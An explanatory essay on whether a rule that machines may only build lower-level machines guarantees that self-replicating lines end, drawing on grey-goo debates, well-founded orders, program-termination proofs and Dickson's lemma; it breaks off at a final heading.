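# Does a rule that machines may only build lower-level machines guarantee that their generations end?

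## The proposal that machines may only build lower-level machines

A self-replicating machine can build a working copy of itself from materials in its surroundings. Its attraction is cheap production. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined a single "egg machine" whose progeny would grow into an industrial complex able to build cities, power stations and spaceships. He added that unwise use of the technology offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster", and Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, count him among the earliest scientists to voice this concern. People have since proposed safeguards, including a rule that a machine may build only machines of a lower level than its own. Each generation would then rank below the one before it, so every line of descent should eventually end. Whether they must end depends on what a level is and on how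 reliably the machines follow the rule.

The rule is a response to the danger of exponential growth. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules), illustrated this growth in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Suppose a machine needs a thousand seconds to copy itself, and every copy sets to work at once. There are two machines after the first thousand seconds, four after the second and eight after the third. After ten hours, or thirty-six such periods, there are about 69 billion. An ordinary machine tool that made one product every thousand seconds would have made thirty-six. Drexler's replicator floated in a bottle of chemicals, and he noted that the chemicals would run out long before the numbers became astronomical. The danger comes from a replicator that can feed on the natural environment, as bacteria do. The result became widely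 known by Drexler's name for it, "grey goo".

Nobody knows whether such machines are possible. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, wrote in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* that someone would have to design them deliberately, and was highly uncertain whether anyone could make them. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported Drexler's argument that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines, though he still held that the laws of physics allow runaway ones.

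Schemes that separate builders from products go back to the same period. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes a "limited assembler system", taken from *Engines of Creation*, in which certain machines build approved consumer goods and neither the machines nor the goods can copy themselves. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* has three tiers, in which super-factories under human control make factories that make small devices to hunt down hostile replicators. Drexler also suggested a loop counter that would shut replicators off after a certain number of generations, according to COMPUTE! (1987), a home-computer magazine. Such a counter is effectively a level, since each copy starts with a lower count than its builder had. Engineers later modelled counters of this kind on dividing cells. The mathematician John von Neumann had remarked that simple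 machines build simpler ones even without a rule.

### The nanobot post and its critics

The fullest statement of a level-by-level rule appears to be a short forum post, *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* (Knight Lee, 2024). Lee proposed the rule as a way to prevent an accidental grey goo, calling it a "random unimportant idea". LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with the risks of advanced technology, lists the post on its *Nanotechnology* index page with the date 9 December 2024. The post drew four comments, two of them replies by Lee.

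Lee observes that everything complex that replicates carries instructions, whether DNA or computer code, and a general-purpose interpreter that acts on them. A bacterium copies its instructions along with the rest of itself, so a copying error that does not kill it passes to all its descendants. Lee would forbid nanobots (microscopic robots) to copy their own instructions. Each new nanobot would instead have to download a set from a higher-level "master nanobot".

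The master holds its instructions in a different format. Its master copy is a set of instructions for producing a normal copy, so it can produce only normal copies. A new master nanobot also needs a master copy, which must come from a bigger, second-order master whose own copy is a set of instructions for producing master copies. In Lee's scheme, no copy of the instructions can make another copy at its own level, roughly as a printing plate, which is cast from a mould, can print pages but cannot cast another plate.

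The hierarchy is meant to limit how far mutations spread. If the instructions in an ordinary nanobot go wrong, the error stays in that nanobot, because the next one gets its instructions from a master. If a master's copy goes wrong, the master passes the error to every nanobot it supplies, but it cannot make another faulty master. Lee thought this safer than having each nanobot check its own instructions, since one large mutation might disable the checking but leave replication intact. The hierarchy would fail only if a mutation created a new way of copying instructions, which Lee considered less likely.

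Thomas Kwa, one of the commenters, thought error checking would be enough. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits beside the data so that the hardware can detect and repair damage, already has an error rate nine orders of magnitude lower than that of human DNA. Kwa argued that with stronger codes, engineers could probably expect less than one error among all the nanobots that will ever exist. A mutation also couldn't easily switch off the checking, because the memory runs every raw bit through error correction before anything can use it.

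Lee conceded the point and added a note at the top of the post saying that checksums (short values computed from the data, which change when the data change) plus error correction were probably enough. Lee also sketched a version in which the meaning of each byte depends on the checksum of the bytes before it, so that a single error turns everything after it into gibberish. A similar idea appeared earlier in the Foresight Guidelines, a code for nanotechnology developers finalised in 1999–2000 and reproduced by Freitas and Merkle. Under the guidelines, any replicating device should encrypt its blueprint so that a copying error randomises the blueprint.

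Another commenter objected that the hierarchy adds complexity and "just moves the problem out one level", because the masters could also mutate or run away. Higher controllers could supervise the controllers, and the number of tiers would grow only slowly with the number of machines. If each controller supervises ten machines, nine tiers are enough for a billion. But it is still unclear why a supervising robot should be less of a risk than a large set of equal ones.

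Lee had two answers. The first was that a mutated machine can corrupt the machines below it but not its equals, so the damage stays local as long as the machines below do not travel far. The second was that a mutation at the very top would still be "a big problem", but the top machines would be few and large, so they might be easier to control or destroy. The first answer is stronger. A faulty master that can make, say, a hundred nanobots an hour adds at most a hundred faulty ones an hour, however many it has already made, and people have some hope of keeping up with such steady growth. The second answer is weaker because it depends on people watching the top machines rather than on the hierarchy protecting itself.

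Kwa's objection is strong against Lee's argument, but it hardly affects the idea that levels bring replication to an end. Lee wanted to stop mutations from spreading. A population of nanobots with perfect error correction would contain no mutants, but it could go on doubling until it ran out of material. Lee's hierarchy does not aim to end replication either. Ordinary nanobots go on multiplying for as long as the masters supply them with instructions, which is what a manufacturer would want. The hierarchy does end any chain of copies in which one set of instructions produces the next. The Foresight Guidelines address the two aims in separate principles, one that replicated information should be error free and another that designs should specifically limit proliferation.

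A compromise that Lee suggested in reply to Kwa shows the difference. A single level of masters could copy their own master copies if they used checksums, and they would install simple, unchecked copies in all the other nanobots. This may be a sensible protection against mutation, but it allows masters to make more masters, and nothing in the design ends that chain.

### From the rule to its conclusion

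Lee's hierarchy of instructions can be extended to machines by giving each machine a level and allowing it to build only machines at lower levels. In a small factory, for example, a foundry at level 3 builds machine tools at level 2, the machine tools build robot arms at level 1, and the arms assemble water pumps at level 0. The pumps build nothing. A builder may skip levels, so the foundry may also make a pump directly.

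A machine's level is its position on the scale the rule uses to compare a builder with its product. In the factory the scale is a plain number, but a designer might instead use size, complexity or the count left on a counter. A line is a sequence of machines in which each was built by the one before it, such as a foundry, a machine tool, an arm and a pump. A floor is a lowest level that machines can occupy and at which they build nothing. In the factory the floor is level 0.

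The comparison "lower than" also has to be a strict order, meaning that nothing is lower than itself, and that if A is lower than B and B is lower than C, then A is lower than C. The first condition rules out plain self-copying. Together, the two conditions also rule out cycles, in which machines of different types build each other. Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, describes two types of robot, each well suited to building the other and neither suited to building its own type. He recommends the arrangement as a safeguard, because the pair can multiply exponentially only where both construction programs and all the raw materials are present together. This makes runaway growth harder, but a ban on self-copying alone would still let the two types build each other for ever. A strict order forbids this, because if each type were lower than the other, each would have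 to be lower than itself.

With these terms the argument for the safeguard takes three premises:

1. The rule requires every machine to be strictly lower than the machine that built it.
2. The scale admits no endless descent: no sequence of levels can go down for ever.
3. Every machine obeys the rule, every time it builds.

Therefore every line ends.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. If some line of machines went on forever, then by the first and third premises each machine in it would be lower than the one before. Their levels would form an endless descending sequence, which the second premise rules out.

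Mathematicians call an order that satisfies the second premise well-founded. The factory's levels satisfy it because a line that starts at level 3 can step down at most three times. Other scales may not. If levels could be any positive fraction, a machine at level 1 could build one at level 1/2, which could build one at level 1/4, and so on without end. A rule that requires only a "lower" level therefore does not guarantee that the line ends.

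The third premise is a claim about hardware, and it is strict because it covers every act of building by every machine. Lee's worry applies here, since a damaged instruction could lead an arm in the factory to build another arm, or a foundry. Kwa's answer applies too, because the premise requires roughly Kwa's standard of less than one expected error among all the nanobots that will ever exist. Error correction may therefore be what keeps the rule in force, although it does not end a line by itself.

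The premises also don't specify where the first machine comes from. No machine in the factory can build a foundry, so people must, and each foundry they build starts new lines. So the factory can run for centuries even if every line ends.

### Three guarantees

The three premises guarantee only that every line ends. They give no known limit on how many machines a line can contain, or on how many machines will ever exist. Someone who worries about runaway machines might want either of those limits too.

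In the four-level factory, no line can contain more than four machines. But a rule can satisfy all three premises without setting a maximum length. Suppose the owners add a planning machine that ranks above every numbered level and may build a foundry at any whole-number level, which then builds downwards one level at a time. If the foundry is at level 5, the line has at most seven machines, counting the planning machine. If it is at level 5 million, the line may have 5,000,002. Every line ends, because it drops to some whole number and then counts down towards zero, but there is no maximum length that applies to all lines.

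Limiting the length of a line of machines does not limit the total number of machines. The rule restricts which machines an arm may build, but not how many. If an arm never wears out and never runs out of parts, it can assemble pumps forever, each at the end of a line of at most four machines. A limit on the total number does, however, limit the length of every line. If no more than a million machines will ever exist, no line can contain more than a million, because no machine can appear twice in the same line.

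The fear of grey goo is that there will be too many machines. In Drexler's illustration, each copy takes a thousand seconds to make, so after ten hours there are 69 billion machines, but the longest line contains only the original and thirty-six successors. A loop counter that shut replicators off after thirty-six generations would limit every line to that length without preventing any of those 69 billion machines.

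## What makes a descending sequence end: a floor and a smallest step

The argument for the safeguard depends on a scale on which no sequence of levels can go down forever. Whole numbers form such a scale, unlike positive fractions. A designer who wants to rank machines by size, precision or complexity therefore needs a way to tell whether the scale behaves like the whole numbers or the fractions.

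### Why whole numbers run out

A well-founded order can leave some levels unranked against each other. The definition in *Software Specification*, course material from the University of Lisbon, requires only a strict order with no infinite decreasing sequence. A drill and a pump, for example, might be unranked against each other. Under the rule, neither could then build the other, and every line of machines would still have to end.

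To prove that the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on are well-founded, suppose a line of machines starts at level n. Each product has a lower level than its builder, and different whole numbers are at least 1 apart, so every step lowers the level by at least 1. The level is therefore at most n − k after k steps, and at most 0 after n steps. No natural number is lower than 0, so the line has at most n steps, or n + 1 machines. Internet routers use the same arithmetic when they subtract 1 from a packet's hop counter and discard the packet at zero.

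Another proof doesn't require counting steps, so it also works for scales that have no fixed step. It uses the principle that every non-empty set of non-negative integers has a least element, which *The Well Ordering Principle* (Meyer, 2012) states. If a line of machines went on forever, the set of their levels would have a least element, and some machine in the line would have that level. But that machine would have built another at a lower level, which would also be in the set. This is a contradiction, so the line must end.

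Meyer warns students that the principle fails for fractions. There is no smallest positive fraction, because half of any positive fraction is smaller.

The Cambridge lecture notes *Well-orderings and ordinals* prove that an order in which every two levels are comparable has no endless descent if and only if every non-empty subset has a least member. The argument about the collection of levels proves one direction. For the other, suppose some non-empty subset has no least member, and pick any member of it. Since that member is not the least, the subset contains a lower one, and another below that. Continuing in this way gives an endless descent.

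The designer can therefore test a scale by looking for any group of levels that has no lowest member. Checking only the scale as a whole can miss such a group. Suppose the permitted levels are zero and all the positive fractions. The scale has a floor at 0, but the positive levels have no lowest member, so a line of machines can descend through them forever without reaching 0.

### A lower bound and a smallest step

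The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... has a lower bound of 0, but it descends forever because its steps shrink. The steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and they eventually become smaller than any given positive amount, so there is no smallest step.

The sequence 0, −1, −2, ... has the opposite fault. Every step is exactly 1, but the sequence has no lower bound. Machines could have such scores if, for example, the score were the difference between a machine's performance and some standard. Overture's *Measure exercise*, written for users of a software-modelling tool, likewise explains that an integer that gets smaller at every call does not prove that a function finishes, because the integers have no lower limit.

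With both conditions in place, a line must end, and a simple formula limits its length. Let s be the score of the first machine, b a lower bound and d the smallest step, where d is greater than 0. Count the first machine as generation 0. Each product scores at least d less than its builder, so the machine in generation k scores at most s − kd. No machine scores less than b, so s − kd cannot be less than b either. Rearranging gives

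k ≤ (s − b) / d.

If the first machine is at level 50, no machine can be below level 0, and each machine must be at least 5 levels below the one that built it, then the line can have at most ten generations after the first machine.

The formula does not require any machine to reach the lower bound. If the score is weight, 0 is a valid lower bound because no machine can weigh less than that, even if the lightest possible machine weighs a gram. A designer can therefore apply the formula without knowing how small or simple a machine can be. If the lower bound is too low, the resulting limit is longer than necessary but still correct.

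In practice, machines would probably stop building well before they reached the bottom of the scale. A machine that scores below a certain level, the building threshold, can no longer build another. This threshold works almost like a lower bound. Every builder must score at least the threshold, so the formula limits how many generations can build. The last builder's product may score below the threshold, and the line ends with that product.

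### Three lines that start at 100

Suppose the first machine scores 100 and the building threshold is 10. The rule requires only that each product score lower than its builder. The table shows the scores in three lines of machines that all obey it.

| Generation | Falls of 10% | Falls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | Falls of exactly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| 2 | 81 | 99.25 | 99 |
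| 3 | 72.9 | 99.125 | 98.5 |
| 10 | 34.87 | 99.00098 | 95 |
| 21 | 10.94 | 99.0000005 | 89.5 |
| 22 | 9.85 (cannot build) | 99.0000002 | 89 |
| 180 | | just above 99 | 10 |
| 181 | | just above 99 | 9.5 (cannot build) |

When each product scores 10% less than its builder, generation n scores 100 × 0.9ⁿ. The score is 10.94 in generation 21 and 9.85 in generation 22, so the machine in generation 22 is below the threshold of 10 and cannot build. Without the threshold this line would never end, because 90% of a positive number is positive. The threshold ends the line by creating a smallest step. Any machine that can build scores at least 10, so its product scores at least 1 point less. With a step of 1, the formula allows up to 90 generations before the score reaches 10. This line ends sooner, at generation 22, because the early drops are much bigger than 1.

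When the falls are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, generation n scores 99 + 1/2ⁿ. The falls always total less than 1, so the score never reaches 99, let alone 10. Every machine in this line is lower than its builder and can still build. A threshold of 99.01 would stop the line at generation 7, which scores about 99.008, but a threshold of exactly 99 would never stop it.

A rule that every fall must be at least 0.5 rules out such a line. Falling from 100 to 10 then takes at most 180 steps (90 divided by 0.5), so every line reaches the threshold within 180 generations. In the slowest case, every fall is exactly 0.5 and the machine in generation 180 scores exactly 10. It can still build one product, which scores 9.5 and builds nothing, so the line contains 182 machines, including the first.

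All three lines use the same continuous scale, starting point and threshold. On a continuous scale, a line can descend forever, but it doesn't have to. A threshold guarantees an end only if the rule forces the line down to it. To argue that machines must stop reproducing because a crude enough machine cannot build, one also has to show that their descendants must become that crude.

Better engineering makes it harder to show that a line must end. The more accurately a machine can build, the closer its product's score can be to its own, and the longer the line can last. If the drops in score differ between lines, the lines still building after many generations will tend to be those with small drops. Inaccurate early machines, which might lose 10% of their score at each generation, would then be a poor guide to how long the best lines could last.

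### Scales that end without a smallest step

A lower bound and a smallest step together guarantee an end, but the smallest step is not necessary. The falls can shrink, provided they shrink slowly enough. Suppose they are at least 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These fractions eventually become smaller than any positive amount, but their sum grows without limit, so the score must reach any threshold. The guarantee would be worthless in practice, though, because the falls could take about 7 × 10³⁸ generations to add up to 90. At a thousand seconds per generation, as in Drexler's illustration, that is more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe.

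A scale can rule out endless descent even if it has no smallest step between levels. *Well-orderings and ordinals* gives the set 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on (the numbers 1 − 1/n, for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on), together with the number 1. If these numbers are the levels, neighbouring levels get closer and closer together as they approach 1, and a machine at level 1 may build one at level 0.999999 or at any higher fraction in the set.

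Yet every line on this scale ends. The machine at level 1 must build its product at some level 1 − 1/n, and only n − 2 levels lie below that. If the product is at 0.999999, then n is a million, and the whole line can contain at most a million machines. The levels lie between 1/2 and 1, but their order is the same as in the factory with a planning machine on top, so here too no maximum length applies to all lines.

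Whether a descending line must end depends on which side of a value the levels crowd together. If the levels are instead the numbers 1 + 1/n, again for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on, a line can descend through 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on for ever without reaching 1, even though the gaps between neighbours are the same size as before. Levels that crowd together just above some value make this possible, as happened just above 99. Crowding just below a value does not, because a descending line moves away from those levels.

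Mathematicians use ordinal numbers to describe scales of this kind. A well-ordering is an order in which any two members are comparable and no sequence descends for ever. The textbook chapter *Ordinal Numbers* introduces the ordinals as the "order-types" of well-ordered sets. An order-type is the shape of an order, regardless of what its members are. The levels 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... have the same shape as 0, 1, 2, ..., because we can pair the two lists off in order with nothing left over. This shape is called ω (omega). Adding the level 1 on top gives ω + 1, which is a different shape because it has a highest member.

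*Well-orderings and ordinals* also combines all the numbers 1 − 1/n with all the numbers 2 − 1/n, which gives one copy of ω on top of another. A machine at level 2 − 1/4 has only two levels beneath it in the upper block, so its line can include at most two more machines there before it drops to the lower block. It may enter the lower block at any level, however high, but only finitely many levels lie below that one. So the line must end, but nobody can calculate a maximum length for it in advance. Counting the levels below the first machine gives a limit only when there are finitely many of them.

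### Rounding a score into levels

A designer who must use a continuous score can restore the guarantee by grouping scores into levels. Suppose level 0 covers scores from 0 up to but not including 10, level 1 covers scores from 10 up to but not including 20, and so on. If each machine must be at a lower level than its builder, a line that starts with a machine scoring 100, which is at level 10, can take at most ten steps and contain at most eleven machines. Level 0 is the floor, so a machine that scores below 10 can't build another.

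The guarantee depends on each product being at least a whole level below its builder. If the rule requires only a lower score, dividing the scores into levels does not make a line end. The line with falls of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on goes from level 10 to level 9 at its first step and stays at level 9 forever. Also requiring each product's level to be no higher than its builder's would not stop that line.

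Rounding does not create a smallest step in the score itself. A machine that scores 90 may build one that scores 89.9, because the first is at level 9 and the second at level 8. But the next product must score below 80, so the line cannot take two such small steps in a row. Rounding also forbids some harmless products. A machine that scores 99 cannot build one that scores 91, even though that score is 8 points lower. Narrower levels rule out fewer harmless products but allow longer lines.

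Computers also round numbers, which can determine whether a line ends. Hoare (1969), a founding paper on proofs about programs, observed that computer arithmetic differs in several respects from the arithmetic familiar to mathematicians. Suppose a computer stores each score in the common 64-bit format, in which neighbouring numbers near 99 are about 0.00000000000001 apart. In the line that approaches 99, the stored score reaches exactly 99 at generation 47, and later falls are too small to change it. A check that required a strictly lower stored score would then refuse the next product, while one that accepted an equal score would let the line continue for ever.

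### Why the step must exceed the measurement error

The formula uses true scores, but an inspector has only measurements. Suppose each measurement may be wrong by up to e either way, and the rule requires a measured fall of at least d. In the worst case, the inspector measures the builder e too high and its product e too low, so the true fall may be as small as d − 2e. The rule therefore guarantees that the line ends only if d is greater than 2e, and the limit becomes (s − b) / (d − 2e).

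In the example with a smallest step of 0.5, an error of up to 0.1 in each score means that the true falls may be as small as 0.3. A line may then take 300 generations to fall from 100 to 10, rather than 180. With an error of up to 0.25, a perfect copy can pass inspection, so the line is no longer guaranteed to end. With an error of up to 0.3, a product can pass even if its true score is 0.1 higher than its builder's.

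Random errors are unlikely to take their worst values in the same direction at every generation. A systematic difference between how builders and products are measured is more worrying. If inspectors always measured builders while they were warm from work and products while they were cold, and heat raised the reading, the same error would occur every time. An instrument that reads too high by the same amount for every machine does no harm, because the error cancels when the inspector subtracts one score from the other.

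Rounding does not remove the problem. A machine whose true score is 90 may measure 90.1 when inspectors treat it as a builder, which puts it at level 9. Its exact copy may measure 89.9, which puts it at level 8, so it appears to have dropped a level. Designers could leave gaps between the levels that are wider than any measurement error, and reject machines whose scores fall in them.

An easier remedy is for inspectors to measure each machine once, when it is new, and record its score. When the machine later builds another, they compare the new machine's score with the builder's recorded score instead of measuring the builder again. Each recorded score must then be at least d lower than the one before it, so errors don't add up along the line. Only the errors in the first and last scores affect the limit, which is (s − b + 2e) / d generations. With a step of 0.5 and an error of 0.3, the rule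 would fail if builders were measured again, but with recorded scores the line reaches the threshold within 181 generations.

Under this arrangement, the step need not exceed the error. The recorded score is now the machine's level, in effect a counter, and the guarantee depends on nobody altering it. Recording the score also does not protect against random failures of the rule itself, such as a faulty controller that builds a machine without inspection.

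### The same argument in proofs that programs halt

Programmers face a similar problem when they want to show that a program will stop. Alan Turing offered a solution in *Checking a large routine*, a talk he gave at the opening conference of the EDSAC computer in Cambridge on 24 June 1949 (Turing Archive, AMT/B/8).

Turing's example was a program that calculates a factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, by repeated addition. It has an outer loop, which a number r counts upwards to n, and an inner loop, which a number s counts upwards to r. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces Turing's advice to the programmer, who should supply "a quantity which is asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". Turing gave the quantity first as an ordinal and then, in what he called a "less highbrow form", as the integer

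2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k,

where k is a small number that marks the current place in the program.

When the outer loop begins a new round, n − r falls by 1, but the other two parts of this quantity, r − s and k, rise. The total still falls because n − r is multiplied by 2⁸⁰, so its drop outweighs those rises. Turing's ordinal also falls, because it combines the three parts into one scale by ranking them in order of importance.

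Turing's requirement that a quantity "decrease continually" guarantees an end only because of the scale he chose, since the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... also decreases continually but never ends. His two versions use the ordinals and the non-negative integers, neither of which contains an endless descending sequence. He added that the quantity could serve as an upper bound on the time until the machine stops, though the bound may be very loose. Calculating the factorial of 10 takes 45 additions, but Turing's integer is above 10²⁵ at the start of the first round.

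Wiedijk writes in *A large routine* that people seem not to have properly appreciated the paper at the time. The American computer scientist Robert Floyd later established the method, and in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967) he credited the underlying ideas to Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. His method attaches to each point in a program a function whose values lie in a well-ordered set. If every command lowers the value, the program must eventually stop. Manna and Waldinger (1976) called this the conventional way to prove that a program terminates. Computer scientists now call such a function a ranking function, and a machine's level is a ranking function for lines of machines.

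Floyd pointed out that the method proves a global property by local arguments. The checker examines one command at a time and never has to follow a whole run of the program. A factory can be checked the same way. With twenty levels, numbered 0 to 19, a line of descent can pass from the top level to the bottom by 262,144 different routes. An inspector only needs to confirm that each type of machine builds at lower levels, and the rule permits just 190 pairings of a builder's level with a product's level.

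Programmers can now leave much of the checking to software, such as the verifier built into the programming language Dafny. The Dafny reference manual includes a program that searches a list for the number zero. Its ranking function is the length of the list minus the number of items already passed, which falls by 1 each time the search moves on. The Dafny tutorial explains that a programmer can also use a set that loses members at each step, since no set is smaller than the empty set. If a loop is meant to run forever, the programmer can mark it so that the verifier doesn't try to prove that it ends.

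Some programs need that exemption. Floyd gave the example of a mechanical procedure that searches for proofs. In some cases, guaranteeing that such a procedure halts would mean "a fundamental loss of power". The rule for machines causes a similar loss, because a factory that obeys it cannot replace its own foundries.

Less is also required of a ranking function in a program than of a level in a machine, because the ranking function only describes a descent that the program's commands already cause. Dafny's compiler leaves it out of the finished program without changing how the program runs. A machine's level has to control what the machine builds, so the descent is only as reliable as the hardware that reads the level and enforces it.

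## Scales with more than one measure

A designer may want to rank machines by several measures, such as size, speed and the range of things they can make. A machine may then be smaller but faster than its builder, so the rule must define whether it counts as lower. Suppose each measure is a whole number from 0 upwards, so that (3, 4) stands for a machine of size 3 and speed 4. Each measure has a lower bound and a smallest step, so none can keep falling for ever. Whether a line of machines must end still depends on how the rule combines the measures.

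### No higher on any measure

A cautious rule requires each new machine to be no higher than its builder on any measure and lower on at least one. Mathematicians call this comparison the product order. A machine at (3, 4) may build one at (3, 3) or (1, 4), but not one at (2, 5), which would be faster than its builder.

Adding up the grades shows that every line ends. The grades of a machine at (3, 4) sum to 7, and each generation lowers the sum by at least 1, so the line has at most seven steps, or eight machines. In one line that reaches this limit, the machines get slower by one grade per generation until (3, 0), then smaller by one grade per generation until (0, 0). *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices* (Gasarch, 2011) uses the same method on a program with three variables, whose sum falls on every pass through the program's loop even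 though no single variable does.

If the scores can be any positive numbers, a line can stay at size 1 forever while its speed falls through 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. The rule can prevent this by setting a smallest step for each measure and requiring at least one measure to fall by at least its step in every generation. Suppose size starts at 10 with a smallest step of 2, and speed starts at 6 with a smallest step of 0.5. Size can fall by its step at most five times, and speed at most twelve. Since neither can rise, the line can continue for at most 17 generations after the first.

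The rule's drawback is that it forbids every trade-off between measures. Neither a large, slow press nor a small, fast drill could build the other. The problem grows with the number of measures. If machines had unrelated grades on ten measures, and ties were rare, one machine could build the other in only about one pair in 512.

### Measures in order of priority

A designer who cares most about size could rank machines by size first, and compare speeds only when two machines are the same size. This is called the lexicographic order, after the way dictionaries sort words. Under this order, the press may build the drill because the drill is smaller, regardless of their speeds.

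Every line still ends. Size can never rise, so it can fall only a finite number of times. After its last fall, each product must be slower than its builder, and speed can also fall only a finite number of times. The same reasoning works for any number of measures. Turing's ordinal for the factorial program was a priority order of this kind. Gasarch gives an example with four numbers. In each round, a user chooses one of the first three to lower by 1, and the next number then rises by any amount. The program must stop "no matter how much x increases".

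However, the starting grades don't limit the length of a line. A machine at (1, 0) may build one at (0, n), where n is any whole number, and that machine's descendants may slow down by one grade at a time, making a line of n + 2 machines. The machine at (1, 0) is like the planning machine that could build a foundry at any numbered level.

The number of generations again has a limit if products cannot jump to arbitrarily high grades. *The Power of Well-Structured Systems* (2014) points out that an algorithm's states cannot make such jumps, because the algorithm has to construct each state from the one before. The same is probably true of physical builders, which have limited materials and tools. If there is a ceiling on the grades possible at each generation, every machine has only finitely many possible products, and the permitted lines from one starting machine form a tree with finitely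 many branches at each fork. By Kőnig's lemma, a tree like this with no endless path is finite, so there is a longest line.

The longest line may still be extremely long. Figueira, Figueira and colleagues (2010) work through a case in *Ackermannian and Primitive-Recursive Bounds with Dickson's Lemma* in which the first machine is at (3, 3) and the ceiling on both measures starts at 3 and rises by 1 every generation. The longest line begins with four machines of size 3, whose speeds fall from 3 to 0. The ceiling is then 7, so eight machines of size 2 can follow, with speeds falling from 7 to 0. Sixteen machines of size 1 and thirty-two of size 0 come next, making 60 in all.

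Adding another measure lengthens the longest line of machines far more than raising the starting grades does. If the first machine is at (2, 2) and the ceiling starts at 2, the longest line has 21 machines. If the first machine is at (2, 2, 2), with the same ceiling on all three measures, the formula that Figueira and colleagues derive gives a number of machines that is more than 121 million digits long.

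A fixed ceiling on the grades is much more useful. Suppose each of three measures is graded from 0 to 9. A machine's grades, written in order of priority, form a three-digit number that must fall at every generation, so no line can contain more than 1,000 machines.

A priority order also needs inspectors who can recognise exact ties. Suppose they mistake sizes one grade apart for equal. A machine at (0, 2) may then build one at (1, 1), which may build one at (2, 0), because the sizes seem equal and each product is slower. The machine at (2, 0) may build one at (0, 2), because the product is two size grades lower and inspectors can see that difference. The line has returned to its start without breaking the rule as the inspectors apply it. As with a single score, comparing recorded grades prevents this.

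### Lower on most measures

Letting the measures vote may seem fairer than giving one of them priority. Each product would have to be lower than its builder on most measures, for example on two out of three. Suppose the grades are for size, speed and range, in that order, and consider a line of three machines:

- (3, 2, 1)
- (2, 1, 3), which is smaller and slower than the machine before it
- (1, 3, 2), which is smaller and has a narrower range than the machine before it

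The machine at (1, 3, 2) may now build one at (3, 2, 1), which is slower and has a narrower range. The new machine is an exact copy of the first, so the line can repeat the cycle forever. A strict order has no cycles, so "lower on most measures" is not a strict order.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the same pattern in elections, where a majority of voters can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. In *Intransitive Machines*, Poddiakov (2018) uses this pattern to design real mechanisms. One design has three shafts, each with a large gear, a small gear and an empty place. The order is large, small, empty on shaft A; empty, large, small on shaft B; and small, empty, large on shaft C. When any two shafts are joined, only one pair of gears meshes, and the shaft with the smaller gear in that pair turns faster. A therefore turns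 faster than B, B faster than C, and C faster than A.

These loops matter to a designer who ranks machines by testing them against each other instead of grading them separately. Such tests can produce a loop even if the same machine wins each pairing every time. Poddiakov also mentions the remote-controlled robot fights on the television show *BattleBots*, in which lifters tend to beat spinners, spinners tend to beat wedges, and wedges often beat lifters. If the only rule were that a machine must lose to its builder, these three types could build each other in a loop. Ranking the machines by their speed on a common test track would prevent loops, because each machine would have a single number.

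Requiring a larger majority does not guarantee an end. With four measures, a line can go from (4, 3, 2, 1) to (3, 2, 1, 4), then to (2, 1, 4, 3), (1, 4, 3, 2) and back to the start. Every product is lower than its builder on three measures. The same rotation works for ten measures, with each product lower on nine. As long as the rule lets any one measure rise without limit at each step, each measure can recover in turn, and the line can continue forever.

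### Comparing a machine with all its ancestors

The loosest rule of this kind requires a product to be lower than its builder on at least one measure, but lets it be higher on all the others. If the measures are size and speed, in that order, a machine at (1, 0) may build a smaller one at (0, 1). That machine may then build a slower one at (1, 0), so the two types can alternate for ever.

Neither size nor speed could fall forever if the rule required the same measure to fall each time. The generations may never end because the rule accepts any machine that is either smaller or slower than its builder. *Reverse Mathematical Bounds for the Termination Theorem* (2015) makes the general point that two relations may each rule out endless descent while their union allows it.

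The loop disappears if each new machine must pass the same test against every earlier machine in its line (its ancestors), instead of against its builder alone. After (1, 0) and (0, 1), the next machine must be smaller or slower than (1, 0). Nothing is slower than speed 0, so it must have size 0. Similarly, it must have speed 0 to pass the comparison with (0, 1). The only permitted product is therefore at (0, 0), where the line ends.

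#### Dickson's lemma

The test works for any number of measures with whole-number grades because of Dickson's lemma. The lemma states that every infinite sequence of tuples of k non-negative whole numbers contains a tuple that is no higher on any measure than some later tuple. The ancestor test forbids such a pair, so no line can be infinite.

Their way of breaking up a sequence also gives a short proof. For two measures, suppose the first machine is at (a, b) and its line goes on for ever under the ancestor test. Every later machine must have a size below a or a speed below b, so it belongs to at least one of a + b groups, one for each size from 0 to a − 1 and one for each speed from 0 to b − 1. Since there are infinitely many later machines and finitely many groups, at least one group must contain infinitely many machines.

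Suppose the machines in the group are all the same size. Each must be lower than the earlier ones on some measure, which can only be speed. Their speeds would then fall for ever, which is impossible for whole numbers. If the machines share a speed instead, their sizes would have to fall for ever. With three measures, the machines in a group share a grade on one, so the two-measure result applies to the other two. Adding one measure at a time in this way proves the lemma for any number of measures.

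A permitted line can look erratic, as in this example from Figueira and colleagues, where each pair gives a machine's size and speed: (2, 2), (1, 5), (4, 0), (1, 1), (0, 100), (0, 99), (3, 0). Every machine after the first has a size or speed of 0 or 1. At size 0 the speeds fall from 100 to 99, at size 1 they fall from 5 to 1, and at speed 0 the sizes fall from 4 to 3.

#### The length of these lines

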